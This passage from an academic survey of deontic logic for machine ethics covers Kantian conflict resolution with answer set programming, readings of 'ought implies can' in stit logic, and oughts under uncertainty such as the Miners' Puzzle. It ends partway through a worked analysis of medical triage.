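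Wright thinks that this tolerance of conflicting duties is wrong for enforceable law. Actual laws can conflict. If one law requires drivers to stop at stop signs and another forbids stopping in front of military bases, an agency creates a conflict by putting up a stop sign outside a base. Wright therefore reads Kant's claim that a collision of duties is inconceivable as a demand on lawmakers, not a description of legal systems. Nobody could consent to the enforcement of contradictory duties, because enforcing either one would be arbitrary coercion. A logic of law should be able to describe conflicts, but it should also require that someone resolve them.

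Wright takes an example from Carlos Alchourrón in which a minor has intentionally killed someone. One statute requires courts to punish killers and another forbids them to punish minors. If punishment always means imprisonment, ordinary inheritance implies that the court ought to imprison her, even though it also ought not to punish her. Some conflict-tolerant logics, including one that Goble developed separately from the multiple rankings, let one obligation imply another only when the first act is permitted. Punishing her is forbidden, so these logics don't imply a duty to imprison her. But they keep both original obligations, and the judge still doesn't know whether to punish her. Wright compares the contradictions in such logics to icebergs "around which reasoning proceeds gingerly, if at all".

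Wright's alternative treats legal rules as defaults, which apply unless there is a reason to set them aside. It uses answer set programming, a method in which a computer lists every consistent set of conclusions that the facts and rules support. Each rule in the program carries a possible qualification, meaning that it does not apply in this case. For the young killer, the program first finds three answer sets:

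- Both rules are qualified, and nothing follows about punishment.
- The rule about killers is qualified, and the court ought not to punish her.
- The rule about minors is qualified, and the court ought to punish her.

A further constraint requires every answer set to contain a ruling, which eliminates the first answer set. The program's users must then choose one of the other two. Wright calls this "credulous" reasoning, in contrast to "sceptical" reasoning, which accepts only what all the answer sets share. Here they share only the fact that a minor has killed someone, but a court has to give a ruling.

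The same method shows how a ruling becomes part of the law. A program with one rule against murder and another permitting force in self-defence produces two answers for a fatal shooting by someone under attack, one forbidding it and one permitting it. Criminal law has long permitted self-defence, so Wright adds an explicit exception for it to the murder rule, leaving only the second answer. The rule also keeps its general qualification, so later cases can add exceptions for insanity or necessity. Each new qualification doubles the number of combinations to consider, although the constraints eliminate many of them.

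Wright (2022), in *Rightful Machines*, considers another method, belief revision, in which legislators or judges change the rules until they are consistent. Its advantage is that the exceptions appear in the text of the law, whereas a system of defaults may keep two conflicting rules indefinitely and rely on a priority stored elsewhere.

Wright's argument covers only what Kant called duties of right, which others may rightfully enforce. Duties of virtue, such as the duty to help people in need, are not enforceable because people reasonably disagree about what these duties require in particular cases. Where the law has settled a person's rights, duties of right take priority over duties of virtue. Wright uses this priority to explain why most people would not push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley about to kill five others. The man's right not to be killed is a matter of law,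 while the duty to rescue the five is a duty of virtue.

Robot i is in much the same position as the person on the footbridge, since it could kill H1 to help five others. Wright's distinction therefore provides a reason for putting duty first, which E-STIT lacks. This reason holds only if the duty ranking represents settled legal rights, as a ban on killing patients does, so it would not support giving priority to every rule a programmer labels deontological.

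The driver of the trolley faces a harder case, with five people on the main track and one on a side track. Killing any of them would violate a duty of right. Wright suggests that people who would turn the trolley fall back on minimizing the number of violations, much as E-STIT falls back on utility when duty is tied, but does not think this makes the choice right. In Wright's view, the driver's duties remain undetermined until a legitimate authority decides, and different jurisdictions may decide differently, just as US states have different rules for injured people who were partly at fault.

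An automated vehicle cannot wait for a court when a bus enters its lane, so lawmakers would have to foresee the conflict and rule on it beforehand. Wright admits that even a rational authority will fail to foresee some conflicts. In those cases, the answer set program can show that each of two rulings would be consistent, but it contains no basis for choosing between them.

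## Models without utilities and the meanings of "ought implies can"

In Horty's stit logic, a ban on killing can be expressed only through the ranking of outcomes, so the logic favours theories that start from such a ranking. Van Berkel and Lyon add that moral problems are usually hard to measure, and that every available way of assigning utilities creates its own puzzles. Their 2019 temporal logic therefore has no utilities.

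### Ideal worlds for each agent

The logic returns to the method of standard deontic logic, but with a separate relation for each agent. Agent i's relation links each world to the worlds that are ideal for i, and ⊗ᵢA is true when A holds in all of them. The relation has to meet four conditions, each matched by a principle from Murakami's system:

- The ideal worlds belong to the present moment: □A → ⊗ᵢA.
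- At least one of the agent's choices contains only ideal worlds: ⊗ᵢA → ◇[i]A.
- The ideal worlds are the same from every world of the moment: ◇⊗ᵢA → □⊗ᵢA.
- No choice mixes ideal and non-ideal worlds: □([i]A → [i]B) → (⊗ᵢA → ⊗ᵢB).

The modeller marks one or more of each agent's choices as ideal. In the intensive-care case, the modeller could mark robot i's choice to keep the life support on, {w2, w4}, and robot j's choice to give the medicine on time, {w1, w2}. Then ⊗ᵢ¬p and ⊗ⱼ¬q are true. The marks don't show whether robot i's duty comes from a ban on killing or from a sum of well-being.

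Van Berkel and Lyon prove that the logic is sound and complete for models of this kind. Murakami's principles of duty, combined with axioms for time, can therefore be interpreted without any notion of value. The axioms are also sound and complete for models with utilities. Assigning 1 to worlds in which every agent makes an ideal choice and 0 to all others turns a neutral model into a utilitarian one. In the intensive-care case, only w2 gets a 1. Keeping the life support on is then better if the medicine comes on time and equally good if it is late, so it dominates, and robot i has the same duty as before.

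Removing the utilities therefore changes no theorem. It changes what the modeller has to assume.

This equivalence depends on assigning values to worlds, so that a history's value can change from one moment to the next. Horty instead gives each history a single value. In *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, van Berkel (2023) proves that if those values can only be 0 or 1, some combinations of present and future duties have a neutral model but no utilitarian one. He conjectures that all such combinations have a utilitarian model if the values can be any natural number.

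The logic is neutral about where duties come from, but it excludes some ethical theories. For example, it keeps the axiom ◇⊗ᵢA → □⊗ᵢA, which is incompatible with Goble's actualism about the wedding case.

### How a principle becomes a condition on models

Van Berkel distinguishes the rules of a particular ethical theory, such as "one should not lie", from metaethical principles, such as consistency, which any ethical theory should ideally satisfy. Both restrict the models. For example, the rule that robot i must keep the life support on requires p to be false in every world that is ideal for i. A metaethical principle mentions no particular statement, so it restricts only the frame, which consists of the worlds and the relations between them.

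The principle "ought implies can" corresponds to a frame condition. It holds for every possible A exactly when each agent i has a choice that contains only ideal worlds. If i has such a choice and ⊗ᵢA is true, then A holds throughout that choice, so i can guarantee A by making it. If every one of i's choices contains a non-ideal world, let A be true in exactly the ideal worlds. Then ⊗ᵢA is true, but no choice guarantees A. A program can therefore test whether a finite frame built from a hospital's code respects the principle by checking that each agent has a choice containing only ideal worlds.

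### Ten meanings of "can"

Philosophers who accept "ought implies can" disagree about what it requires. Van Berkel and Lyon (2026) formalize ten readings in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, written for the DEON 2020 conference and posted on arXiv in April 2026. The formula ⊗ᵢA means "it ought to be the case for agent i that A", which is weaker than "i ought to see to it that A". The basic models also allow ideal worlds outside the present moment, so what is ideal may be unattainable.

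| Meaning of "can" | Reading | What ⊗ᵢA implies |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | logical possibility | ¬⊗ᵢ¬A |
| | actual possibility | ◇A |
| Ability | ability | ◇[i]A |
| Violability | violability | ◇¬A |
| | refrainability | ◇[i]¬[i]A |
| Opportunity and control | opportunity | ◇A ∧ ◇¬A |
| | ability with opportunity | ◇[i]A ∧ ◇¬A |
| | control | ◇[i]A ∧ ◇[i]¬A |
| Normative | ought to be possible | ⊗ᵢ◇A |
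| | ought to be able | ⊗ᵢ◇[i]A |

**Possibility.** Suppose it ought to be the case for Ann that a window is open. Logical possibility requires only that it is not also obligatory for her that the window is shut. Actual possibility requires that the window can be open now, no matter who would open it, so Ann has no such duty if it is jammed.

**Ability.** Ann has a duty to see to it that the window is open only if one of her choices guarantees that it is. If she is tied to a chair, she has no duty, even if someone else could open it. Horty's logic implies this reading, but it still permits an "obligation" to bring about the inevitable. If the window is welded open, all of Ann's choices guarantee that it is open, so she counts as able to see to it even while tied up. She also has the duty, because whatever is settled is obligatory in Horty's logic.

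**Violability** removes Ann's duty in the welded case, because it requires that the window could be shut. It is enough that a gust of wind might shut it. Refrainability sounds more demanding, since Ann must be able to see to it that she does not see to it that the window is open. However, van Berkel shows that the two are equivalent in stit logic without time. If the window is shut in some world, the choice containing that world does not guarantee an open window, so Ann refrains by making that choice. Neither reading requires that she can fulfil the duty, so neither rules out a duty to cause a lunar eclipse, which anyone can violate.

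**Opportunity and control.** Opportunity requires that the outcome could go either way. Opportunity with ability also requires that the agent can guarantee the outcome, and control requires that the agent can guarantee its opposite too. In the intensive-care case, robot i can keep H1's life support on, which guarantees that at least one patient is well looked after. This outcome fails in w3, so robot i has both opportunity and ability. But robot i cannot prevent the outcome alone, because robot j may give H2 the medicine on time. Under the control reading, robot i therefore has no duty to ensure the outcome, which is hard to accept. Van Berkel also considers the control reading arguably too strong, because it excludes joint efforts in which nobody decides the result alone.

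**Normative readings** of "ought implies can" allow duties that nobody can currently fulfil. A nurse on an understaffed ward may have a duty to check every patient each hour even though she cannot. On these readings, her duty implies only that hourly checks ought to be possible, or that she ought to be able to do them.

### Which readings imply which

In the relational models, some of these principles follow from simple conditions. Logical possibility holds if every world has an ideal world. Actual possibility holds if, in addition, the ideal worlds belong to the present moment. Ability holds if one of the agent's present choices contains only ideal worlds. "Ought to be possible" needs no extra condition, because whatever is true in an ideal world is possible there.

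Some readings of "ought implies can" require that an obligation can be violated. These readings conflict with relational models, where every logical truth is obligatory, because nobody can violate a logical truth. Van Berkel and Lyon respond by applying these readings only to obligations already defined as violable. The violability principle then becomes the claim that if A is obligatory and could be false, A could be false. They concede that their solution may look ad hoc.

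Van Berkel later replaced the relation with a list of sets of worlds for each agent. Each set is the content of one duty, and ⊗ᵢA is true when the set of worlds where A holds is on the list. Logical truths are then obligatory only if the modeller lists the set of all worlds. Each reading of "ought implies can" becomes a condition on the list. The ability reading requires every listed set to contain all the worlds of at least one choice the agent has at the present moment. The control reading also requires that, for every listed set, the agent has a choice that lies wholly outside it.

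The readings then form this hierarchy:

- Control implies ability with opportunity, which implies both ability and opportunity.
- Ability implies actual possibility, and so does opportunity.
- Actual possibility implies logical possibility.
- Opportunity implies violability, which is equivalent to refrainability.
- The two normative readings are independent of all the others and of each other.

For example, actual possibility implies logical possibility, which in this version means that no contradiction is obligatory. If a contradiction were obligatory, then by actual possibility it would be true in some world of the present moment, but no contradiction is true in any world. Similar reasoning shows that each reading in the hierarchy implies the next one down, so a philosopher who accepts the control reading cannot consistently reject logical possibility.

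In the relational version, "ought to be able" also implies "ought to be possible", because being able to guarantee something entails that it is possible, and whatever an obligatory statement entails is also obligatory. A list of duties need not include everything those duties entail, so the implication does not hold when obligations come from such a list.

### How a failed proof becomes a countermodel

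Van Berkel and Lyon use sequent calculi, a type of proof system, to show that some readings are independent. They provide one calculus for each of the sixteen combinations of four optional frame conditions. Every formula in a proof carries the name of a world. To test a formula, a person or program applies the rules backwards from it, trying to make it false and working out which worlds that would require. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the steps form a proof.

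One of their examples asks whether logical possibility implies "ought to be able". The search for a proof of ⊗ᵢp → ⊗ᵢ◇[i]p goes like this:

1. If the formula is false at w, then p holds in every world ideal from w, but ◇[i]p is false in one of them. Call that world v.
2. Since v is ideal, p is true there.
3. Since ◇[i]p is false at v, no choice available there guarantees p. The choice that i makes at v must therefore contain a world z where p is false.
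4. A contradiction would require p to be true at z as well. That would follow if z were ideal, but no rule makes it ideal.

The search never ends, because every new world needs an ideal world of its own, but none of these additions affects z. The worlds found so far already provide a countermodel. If we omit one redundant world from the published version, the countermodel has w in one moment and v and z in another, where the agent's only choice is {v, z}. Each of the three worlds has v as its only ideal world. Logical possibility holds because every world has an ideal world, but the formula is false at w.

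In the countermodel, let p mean "the patient recovers". She recovers in the ideal world, but only by luck, because the agent's choice there could also have led to her death. If we require all worlds in a choice to be ideal whenever one of them is, z becomes ideal too. Step 4 then produces the contradiction, and the search yields a proof.

In this example, a person has to notice that continuing is pointless. According to van Berkel, Lyon had automated that step by 2021 for the version of Horty's logic without time, three years before their joint paper on decision procedures.

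### Duties to act, dilemmas and missed deadlines

Some differences between the readings disappear if every duty is a duty to see to something, as in Horty's logic. ⊗ᵢA then implies ⊗ᵢ[i]A, and applying the actual possibility reading to [i]A gives ◇[i]A, which is the ability reading. Van Berkel conjectures that at most six of the ten readings would remain distinct. So part of the dispute over "can" is about whether "ought" concerns actions or states of affairs.

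The philosopher E. J. Lemmon argued in 1962 that moral dilemmas refute "ought implies can". If someone ought to do something and also ought not to do it, he reasoned, she ought to do both, which is impossible. Van Berkel replies by blaming aggregation, the principle that combines two duties into one. Without it, an agent can have both duties and may be able to fulfil either one. None of the ten readings of "ought implies can" excludes such a dilemma.

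Van Berkel also offers weaker principles that recover some of the lost inferences. One combines two duties only if the agent can fulfil them together. Another extends a duty to its consequences, provided they are not already settled. Adopting both would bring back much of the deontic explosion. Suppose a nurse ought to tell a family the diagnosis and also ought not to tell them. By the principle about consequences, she ought to tell them or go home early. She can fulfil both this new duty and the duty not to tell them by going home early without telling them, so these two duties combine. It follows that she ought to go home early.

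All ten readings concern what an agent can do at the moment of choice, which creates a difficulty when people make themselves unable to act. In a case van Berkel takes from the philosopher Peter Vranas, someone has to submit an essay by a deadline but delays until there is too little time to write it. Under the ability reading, she no longer has the duty, even though her own delay made it impossible. Van Berkel leaves open how a logic should distinguish her from someone who loses the ability through no fault of their own.

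## Obligation when the agent does not know the outcome

Someone who doesn't know the code to a door can still open it by guessing the right digits. Under the ability reading of "ought implies can", she could therefore have a duty to open it, even though she doesn't know which digits would fulfil that duty.

Horty's dominance ought has the same problem, because it is defined using only the histories that pass through the present moment. If two moments look alike to an agent but different choices are best in them, the agent's duty depends on something the agent cannot find out.

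### Three bets on a hidden coin

*A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) describes three puzzles that Horty devised about what an agent ought to do when she does not know the outcome. In each, Ben places a coin on a table, heads up or tails up, and hides it. Ann then bets on heads, bets on tails or declines to bet. A correct bet pays €10 and a wrong one pays nothing. The puzzles differ only in how much Ann is paid for declining.

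| Puzzle | Payment for declining | Plain dominance ought | Why this is odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €5 | Ann ought to bet | she could end up with nothing instead of a certain €5 |
| 2 | €10 | Ann has no duty to decline | declining pays the top prize without any risk |
| 3 | nothing | Ann ought to win | she has no way of knowing how |

Ben has already placed the coin, so Ann is at one of two moments. In the first puzzle, she ought to bet on whichever side the coin shows. She ought to bet at both moments, so she knows that she ought to bet. In the second puzzle, the correct bet is as good as declining at both moments, so she has no duty to decline. In the third, she knows that she ought to win, but this doesn't help her choose a side.

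The verdicts become sensible if Ben places the coin at the same moment Ann bets. The dominance procedure then treats heads and tails as separate cases. Ann has no duty either way in the first puzzle, ought to decline in the second, and ought to bet in the third but has no duty to win. But the timing of Ben's action does not change what Ann can see.

### Objective and subjective oughts

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen respond by distinguishing two oughts. The objective ought, ⊗ᵢA, is Horty's dominance ought. The subjective ought, written ⊗ˢᵢA here, depends on what the agent knows. To define it, they add a relation that links the worlds agent i cannot tell apart. KᵢA ("i knows that A") is true when A holds in every world that i cannot tell apart from the current one.

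The relation has to meet two conditions:

- An agent cannot tell apart the worlds within its own choice. It therefore knows nothing about the outcome beyond what its own action guarantees.
- If an agent cannot tell a world of one moment from a world of another, then every world of the first moment has such a counterpart in the second. Together with the first condition, this means that the agent has the same actions available at both.

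A choice C therefore has a counterpart Cₘ at each moment m that the agent might be at. For Ann, betting on heads when the coin shows heads has a counterpart in betting on heads when it shows tails. With finitely many choices, the definition is:

- C ⪯ₛ C′ when Cₘ ∩ S ≤ C′ₘ ∩ S for every such moment m and every case S at m.
- C is subjectively optimal when no available choice C′ is strictly better, meaning that C ⪯ₛ C′ holds and C′ ⪯ₛ C does not.
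- ⊗ˢᵢA is true when A holds throughout every counterpart of every subjectively optimal choice.

Hidden facts in effect become extra cases, so the three puzzles have the same results as they would if Ben and Ann acted together. The 2019 paper mistakenly lists declining as subjectively optimal in the third puzzle. Betting on heads pays €10 or nothing and declining always pays nothing, so betting dominates. *Logics of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) gives the corrected result.

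Neither the objective nor the subjective ought implies the other. In the second puzzle, Ann has a subjective but no objective duty to decline, and in the third, she has an objective but no subjective duty to win. The subjective ought satisfies a stronger version of "ought implies can", ⊗ˢᵢA → ◇KᵢA, which requires that the agent can knowingly see to A. An agent who has a subjective duty also always knows that she has it.

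Ramírez Abarca and Broersen prove their axioms sound and complete for models with two sets of values, one for each ought. For models with a single set of values, Ramírez Abarca proves completeness for each ought separately, but describes completeness for the two together as an open problem.

Horty's own solution ranks types of action, such as betting on heads, across the moments the agent cannot tell apart. Ramírez Abarca shows that converting models with action types into models without them also preserves the duties this ranking produces, if each agent has finitely many choices. The conversion requires dropping the case-by-case comparison of other agents' choices, a comparison that Horty's knowledge-based ought doesn't use.

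### Why dominance is not enough for the miners

The Miners' Puzzle comes from an unpublished 1988 paper by Derek Parfit. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B of a flooding mine, and their rescuers do not know which. The rescuers can block only one shaft. Blocking the right one saves all ten, and blocking the wrong one drowns them all. If the rescuers block neither, one miner dies.

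It seems clear that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. But if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if the miners are in B, they ought to block B. The miners are in either A or B, so the rescuers apparently ought to block a shaft after all.

Most responses to the miners puzzle restrict this kind of reasoning by cases. Ramírez Abarca instead argues that the puzzle comes from confusing objective and subjective oughts. The rescuers objectively ought to block the shaft with the miners in it, but they have no subjective duty to block either shaft.

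This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't oblige the rescuers to leave both shafts open. Blocking A saves ten or none, and blocking neither saves nine wherever the miners are, so neither choice dominates the other. Under the subjective ought, the rescuers may therefore guess where the miners are and risk all ten lives to save one more. Ruling this out requires comparing the size and likelihood of the gains and losses.

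### Beliefs as probabilities

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, add probabilities to represent beliefs. For a choice C, they take every history in C and its counterparts, multiply its value by the probability the agent gives it, and add up the results:

EUᵢ(C) = Σ P(h | what i knows when making C) × value(h)

Agent i has a belief-based duty to see to A when A holds throughout every choice with the highest expected utility and throughout all counterparts of those choices.

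Their example is based on the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly unless the patient has an empty stomach. The patient ate an hour before admission, but the chart is wrong. Getting the patient ready for surgery has value 1, killing the patient has value −1, and withholding the anaesthetic has value 0. The anaesthetist gives a probability of 0.9 to an empty stomach:

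- Giving the anaesthetic: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8
- Withholding it: 0

She therefore has a belief-based duty to give the anaesthetic. Objectively, she ought to withhold it, because the patient has in fact eaten. Subjectively, she has no duty either way, because giving it is better if the patient has not eaten and worse if the patient has.

The result depends on treating a death as no worse than a successful preparation is good. The verdict changes when the death is given a value of −9. At −10, for example, giving the anaesthetic would be worth −0.1, and she ought to withhold it.

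The formula can also contradict dominance, because it uses probabilities conditional on the agent's own choice. Suppose that giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 and withholding it 1 if the stomach is empty, and that both are worth 0 if it is full. Giving it dominates. But suppose the probability of an empty stomach is 0.1 if she gives the anaesthetic and 0.9 if she withholds it. Giving it is then worth 0.2 and withholding it 0.9, so her belief-based duty is to withhold it, even though nothing she does now can change whether the patient ate earlier. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use a variant of this kind to show that a subjective duty need not be a belief-based one. To prevent conflicts with dominance, the modeller can give the hidden facts the same probabilities whatever the agent chooses.

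The axioms for this logic are sound and complete, and a computer can decide whether any formula is a theorem. The completeness proof covers models with three sets of values, one for each ought, so principles that hold only when all three use the same values may not follow from the axioms. In the formulas, "agent i believes that A" means that i gives A probability 1, and a conditional version describes what i would believe after learning something new. The formulas cannot state that something is 90 per cent likely, so one has to calculate the anaesthetist's duty in the model.

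### Deontic Action Model Logic

Cignarale also uses expected value but assigns duties to named actions. In his Deontic Action Model Logic, each world has a natural number for its desirability, and each action has a precondition that determines which worlds it could lead to. The agent's expected value for an action is the average desirability of those worlds that the agent considers possible. The formula Oᵢ(α | φ) means that agent i ought to do α under the condition φ. It is true when i can do α, φ holds afterwards, and no other available action has a higher expected value.

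For the miners, the desirability of a world is the number of survivors.

| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers therefore ought to block neither shaft. If they learned that the miners were in A, blocking A would be worth 10 and leaving both open would be worth only 9, so they ought to block A.

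The logic treats all worlds as equally likely, so the verdict can depend on how finely the modeller describes them. Suppose the model distinguishes ten possible positions in shaft A but only one in shaft B. Blocking A then saves ten people in ten of the eleven worlds, an average of about 9.1, and becomes obligatory even though the rescuers have learned nothing new. Cignarale plans to add explicit probabilities, which would solve this problem.

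Ties cause another difficulty. If blocking neither shaft saved only four miners, blocking A and blocking B would tie for best at 5. Cignarale's definition would make each obligatory, although the rescuers can block only one shaft. Under Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's definition, their only obligation would be to block one shaft or the other.

The logic can also describe what one agent ought to tell another. In Cignarale's second example, Alice has to choose between two drugs for a patient. The first almost always works, but is useless if the patient has a certain allergy. The second works 40 per cent of the time, with or without the allergy. Alice doesn't know whether the patient has the allergy, so the first drug is worth (100 + 0)/2 = 50 to her and she ought to give it. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic. If she tells Alice, the first drug is worth 0 and Alice ought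 to give the second.

Cignarale concludes that Bethany ought to tell Alice, under the condition that Alice then knows of the allergy and ought to give the second drug. This conclusion depends entirely on the condition. When the model evaluates Bethany's action, it leaves open which drug Alice will give, so speaking and staying silent are each worth (0 + 40)/2 = 20 to Bethany. Without the condition, she therefore has both a duty to speak and a duty to stay silent.

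Cignarale offers a proof that the axioms are sound and complete, but one axiom fails as printed. Under this axiom, Oᵢ(α | ¬φ) is true exactly when α is possible and Oᵢ(α | φ) is false. In the world where the rescuers block A and save all ten miners, blocking A is possible, but they have no duty to block it under the condition that the miners are in A, because blocking neither shaft has a higher expected value. By the axiom, they would have a duty to block A under the condition that the miners are *not* in A. Also requiring α to have the highest expected value repairs the axiom.

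### Blame and excuses

The anaesthetist violated her objective duty but did what she ought to do given her beliefs. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen consider this a good reason to excuse her. Conversely, a rescuer who blocks A on a hunch and saves all ten miners fulfils an objective duty but violates a belief-based one.

Criminal law draws finer distinctions. It usually requires both a guilty act and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'* (Broersen, 2009) starts from the modes of *mens rea* that American law recognizes, listed here from most to least culpable.

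| Mode | The agent's state of mind | Excuse that no longer works |
|---|---|---|
| Purposefully | aimed at the result | – |
| Knowingly | was certain of the result | "I meant no harm" |
| Recklessly | knowingly risked the result | "I wasn't sure it would happen" |
| Negligently | was unaware, but a reasonable person would have known | "I didn't realize" |
| Strict liability | irrelevant | any excuse about state of mind |

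Broersen treats each mode as the violation of a different kind of obligation. The stronger the obligation, the fewer excuses there are for violating it. He formalizes every mode except the first, which would require an account of goals and intentions. The table does not cover conduct that involves no guilty act. For example, a man who is thrown off a building and kills a passer-by by landing on them has not committed a guilty act, even if he knew he was about to hit them.

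The anaesthetist did not knowingly kill the patient, but in the 2021 model she knowingly took a 10 per cent risk of doing so, which looks like recklessness on Broersen's reading. The legal definition also requires that a law-abiding person would have refrained. Expected utility doesn't determine whether such a person would have, or whether the anaesthetist was negligent. An anaesthetist who never reads charts but is confident that all her patients have empty stomachs would have the same belief-based duty. Blaming her requires a standard for what she should have believed.

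Ramírez Abarca adopts three categories of responsibility from Broersen's later work. In the intensive-care case, robot i is *causally* responsible for H1's death if it unplugs a cable without knowing that it powers her life support. If it knows what the cable does, it is also *informationally* responsible. If it unplugs the cable in order to kill her, it is *motivationally* responsible too. The doctrine of double effect also distinguishes between intending a death and merely foreseeing it. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) combines operators for knowledge, belief, obligation and intention to define several modes of responsibility.

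Not knowing how to do something can also be an excuse. Ramírez Abarca's example is a doctor who ought to stop a patient's bleeding but doesn't know how. Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan had already studied a different case in 2006, in which the doctor doesn't know that the patient is bleeding. In their work, learning about the bleeding can create the duty to stop it.

### Does expected value favour one ethical theory?

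Ramírez Abarca and Broersen argue that calculating expected value need not make these logics utilitarian. To "accommodate a variety of different approaches", they leave the meaning of "utility" open, as Horty did. Utility could represent total well-being, average well-being or a measure that gives weight to equality. It could also be lower when a promise is broken.

This reply only partly succeeds because expected value, unlike dominance, also depends on how much better one outcome is than another. A theory that only ranks saving ten miners above saving nine, and saving nine above saving none, does not determine what to do in the Miners' Puzzle. If saving none is worth 0 and saving ten is worth 10, valuing saving nine at 9 favours blocking neither shaft, while valuing it at 4 favours blocking one.

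Absolute prohibitions are harder to represent. If killing has a finite penalty, a large enough benefit can outweigh it. If the penalty is infinite, any chance of killing someone makes a choice infinitely bad, which would rule out most surgery. A modeller could instead exclude forbidden choices and then maximize expected value among the rest, but they would still have to decide how likely a death must be before a choice counts as forbidden.

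Expected value also assumes a particular attitude to risk. Cignarale acknowledges that it is only one way to respond to uncertain outcomes and leaves others to future work. One alternative is maximin, which selects the choice whose worst outcome is best. The table compares the rules, assuming that heads and tails are equally likely, as are the two shafts.

| Case | Objective dominance | Subjective dominance | Expected value | Maximin |
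|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle 1 | bet correctly | no duty | no duty | decline |
| Puzzle 2 | no duty to decline | decline | decline | decline |
| Puzzle 3 | bet correctly | bet | bet | no duty |
| Miners | block the right shaft | no duty | block neither | block neither |
| Anaesthetist | withhold | no duty | give | withhold |

Expected value preserves every subjective duty in the table, and does so in general if every possibility has nonzero probability and the probabilities of the hidden facts do not depend on the agent's choice. Subjective dominance is therefore the safer choice for a modeller who doesn't want to take a position on how to weigh risks, though it often yields no duty. Maximin builds in such a position, since it would forbid the anaesthetist to act however small the chance of a full stomach, as long as she could not rule it out.

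*Risk, Ignorance, and What We Ought to Do* rejects both expected utility and maximin as guides in one-off decisions under risk and in decisions made in ignorance. It argues that people in these cases cannot know what they ought to do, and that the miners puzzle gives us no reason to abandon any principle of classical logic. This view avoids having to choose an attitude to risk, but the rescuers in the puzzle must still decide what to do with their sandbags.

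## Medical triage worked through under rival theories

Triage means deciding which patients receive which resources, and when. On an ordinary day it mostly determines the order of treatment, but when ventilators or intensive-care beds run out, it also determines who goes without. Hospitals then face much the same choice as the rescuers in the Miners' Puzzle, although hospitals have published rules for making it.

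### What triage guidelines combine

In *Systemising triage*, Meier (2022) compared national guidelines from the COVID-19 pandemic and traced their criteria to theories of distributive justice. The table lists some of the positions he found.

| Principle | Who goes first | Adopted by | Rejected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most lives saved | whoever is likeliest to leave intensive care alive | Austria, Germany, Switzerland, Southern Africa, Canada | – |
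| Most years of life saved | whoever is likely to gain the most years | Canada, Ireland, Pakistan, British Medical Association | – |
| Need or urgency | the most seriously ill | Sweden | – |
| Equal chances | the winner of a lottery | Canada, for patients with similar prognoses | Switzerland |
| Order of arrival | the first to arrive | Spain, British Medical Association | Canada, Pakistan, Switzerland |

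The table omits prognosis because it is an estimate, and an estimate alone does not determine who should be treated first. A doctor who wants to save the most lives will prefer the patient with the better prognosis, but one who puts need first may have to prefer the patient with the worse prognosis.

Joebges and Biller-Andorno (2020), in *Ethics guidelines on COVID-19 triage*, found no support for lotteries or first come, first served in six European guidelines. They used a different British document from the one Meier used, which explains the apparent disagreement about the United Kingdom. *Ethical Guidance for Hard Decisions*, a review of early guidelines, also reports strong agreement on maximizing benefit. Patients' wishes were equally prominent, but only a minority of guidelines explicitly made them part of the procedure.

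Few people defend treating patients in order of arrival. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a guide for neurosurgeons, warns that this would encourage crowding or even violence near hospitals. It would also favour people who live nearby and disadvantage those who fell ill later, perhaps because they followed distancing rules more strictly.

### A drug that saves one patient or five

Suppose a hospital can give its whole supply of a drug to one patient or divide it among five others. Patients who receive the drug will live, and those who don't will die. This invented example has a single agent and no uncertainty, so Horty's procedure involves only one case.

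If the value of a world is the number of survivors, treating the one patient is worth 1 and treating the five is worth 5. Treating the five dominates, so the hospital ought to see to it that the five live. Expected value and maximin give the same result because each choice has only one outcome. The Meinong–Chisholm formula does too, since the hospital can bring about the best world on its own.

The verdict depends on counting lives rather than years of life. If the one patient would live for another 60 years and each of the five for another 10, treating the one saves 60 years and treating the five saves 50, so a rule that counts years requires treating the one. Someone who cares most about equal chances might instead toss a coin, which gives all six patients a 50 per cent chance of treatment. The philosopher John Taurek defended that answer in 1977.

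Counting survivors also makes the drug case equivalent to robot i's choice between H1 and the five people on the waiting lists. Many people who would divide the drug would still refuse to kill H1 for her organs. A ranking of worlds can represent their view only if the description of each world includes how people die.

### One ventilator and two patients

In a second invented example, two patients need the only available ventilator. Patient A arrived first and has a 30 per cent chance of surviving with it. Patient B has an 80 per cent chance. Neither can survive without it. The doctor can give it to A, give it to B, or toss a fair coin and give it to the winner.

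The doctor does not know whether either patient would respond to treatment and cannot influence whether they do. Each combination of responses can therefore serve as a state of nature, which the dominance procedure treats as a separate case. The table shows the number of survivors.

| | Both would respond | Only A would | Only B would | Neither would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Give it to A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
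| **Give it to B** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Toss a coin** | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

Giving the ventilator to A is better if only A would respond, and giving it to B is better if only B would. A coin flip may pick the wrong patient in either case. None of these three options dominates another, so the dominance ought doesn't determine who should get the ventilator. It would still rule out leaving it unused, because that saves nobody in any case and all three options dominate it.

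Shea-Blymyer and Abbas informally describe Horty's theory as "the logic of utility maximization". The description fits the drug case, but here the theory permits an option that saves far fewer people on average. It would still permit that option even if A's chance were 1 per cent and B's 99, because dominance does not depend on probabilities.

The lack of a verdict also depends on the possibility that only A would respond. Suppose that both patients have the same disease and B's is milder, so that any treatment that works for A would also work for B. This rules out the second column. Giving the ventilator to B is then at least as good as giving it to A in the three remaining cases and better in one, so the doctor ought to give it to B. A modeller who represents the patients' responses as the choices of two agents cannot remove that column, because the independence of agents requires every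 combination of choices to be possible. The modeller would have to treat nature as one agent with three choices.

Expected value does use the probabilities:

- Give it to A: 0.3 lives
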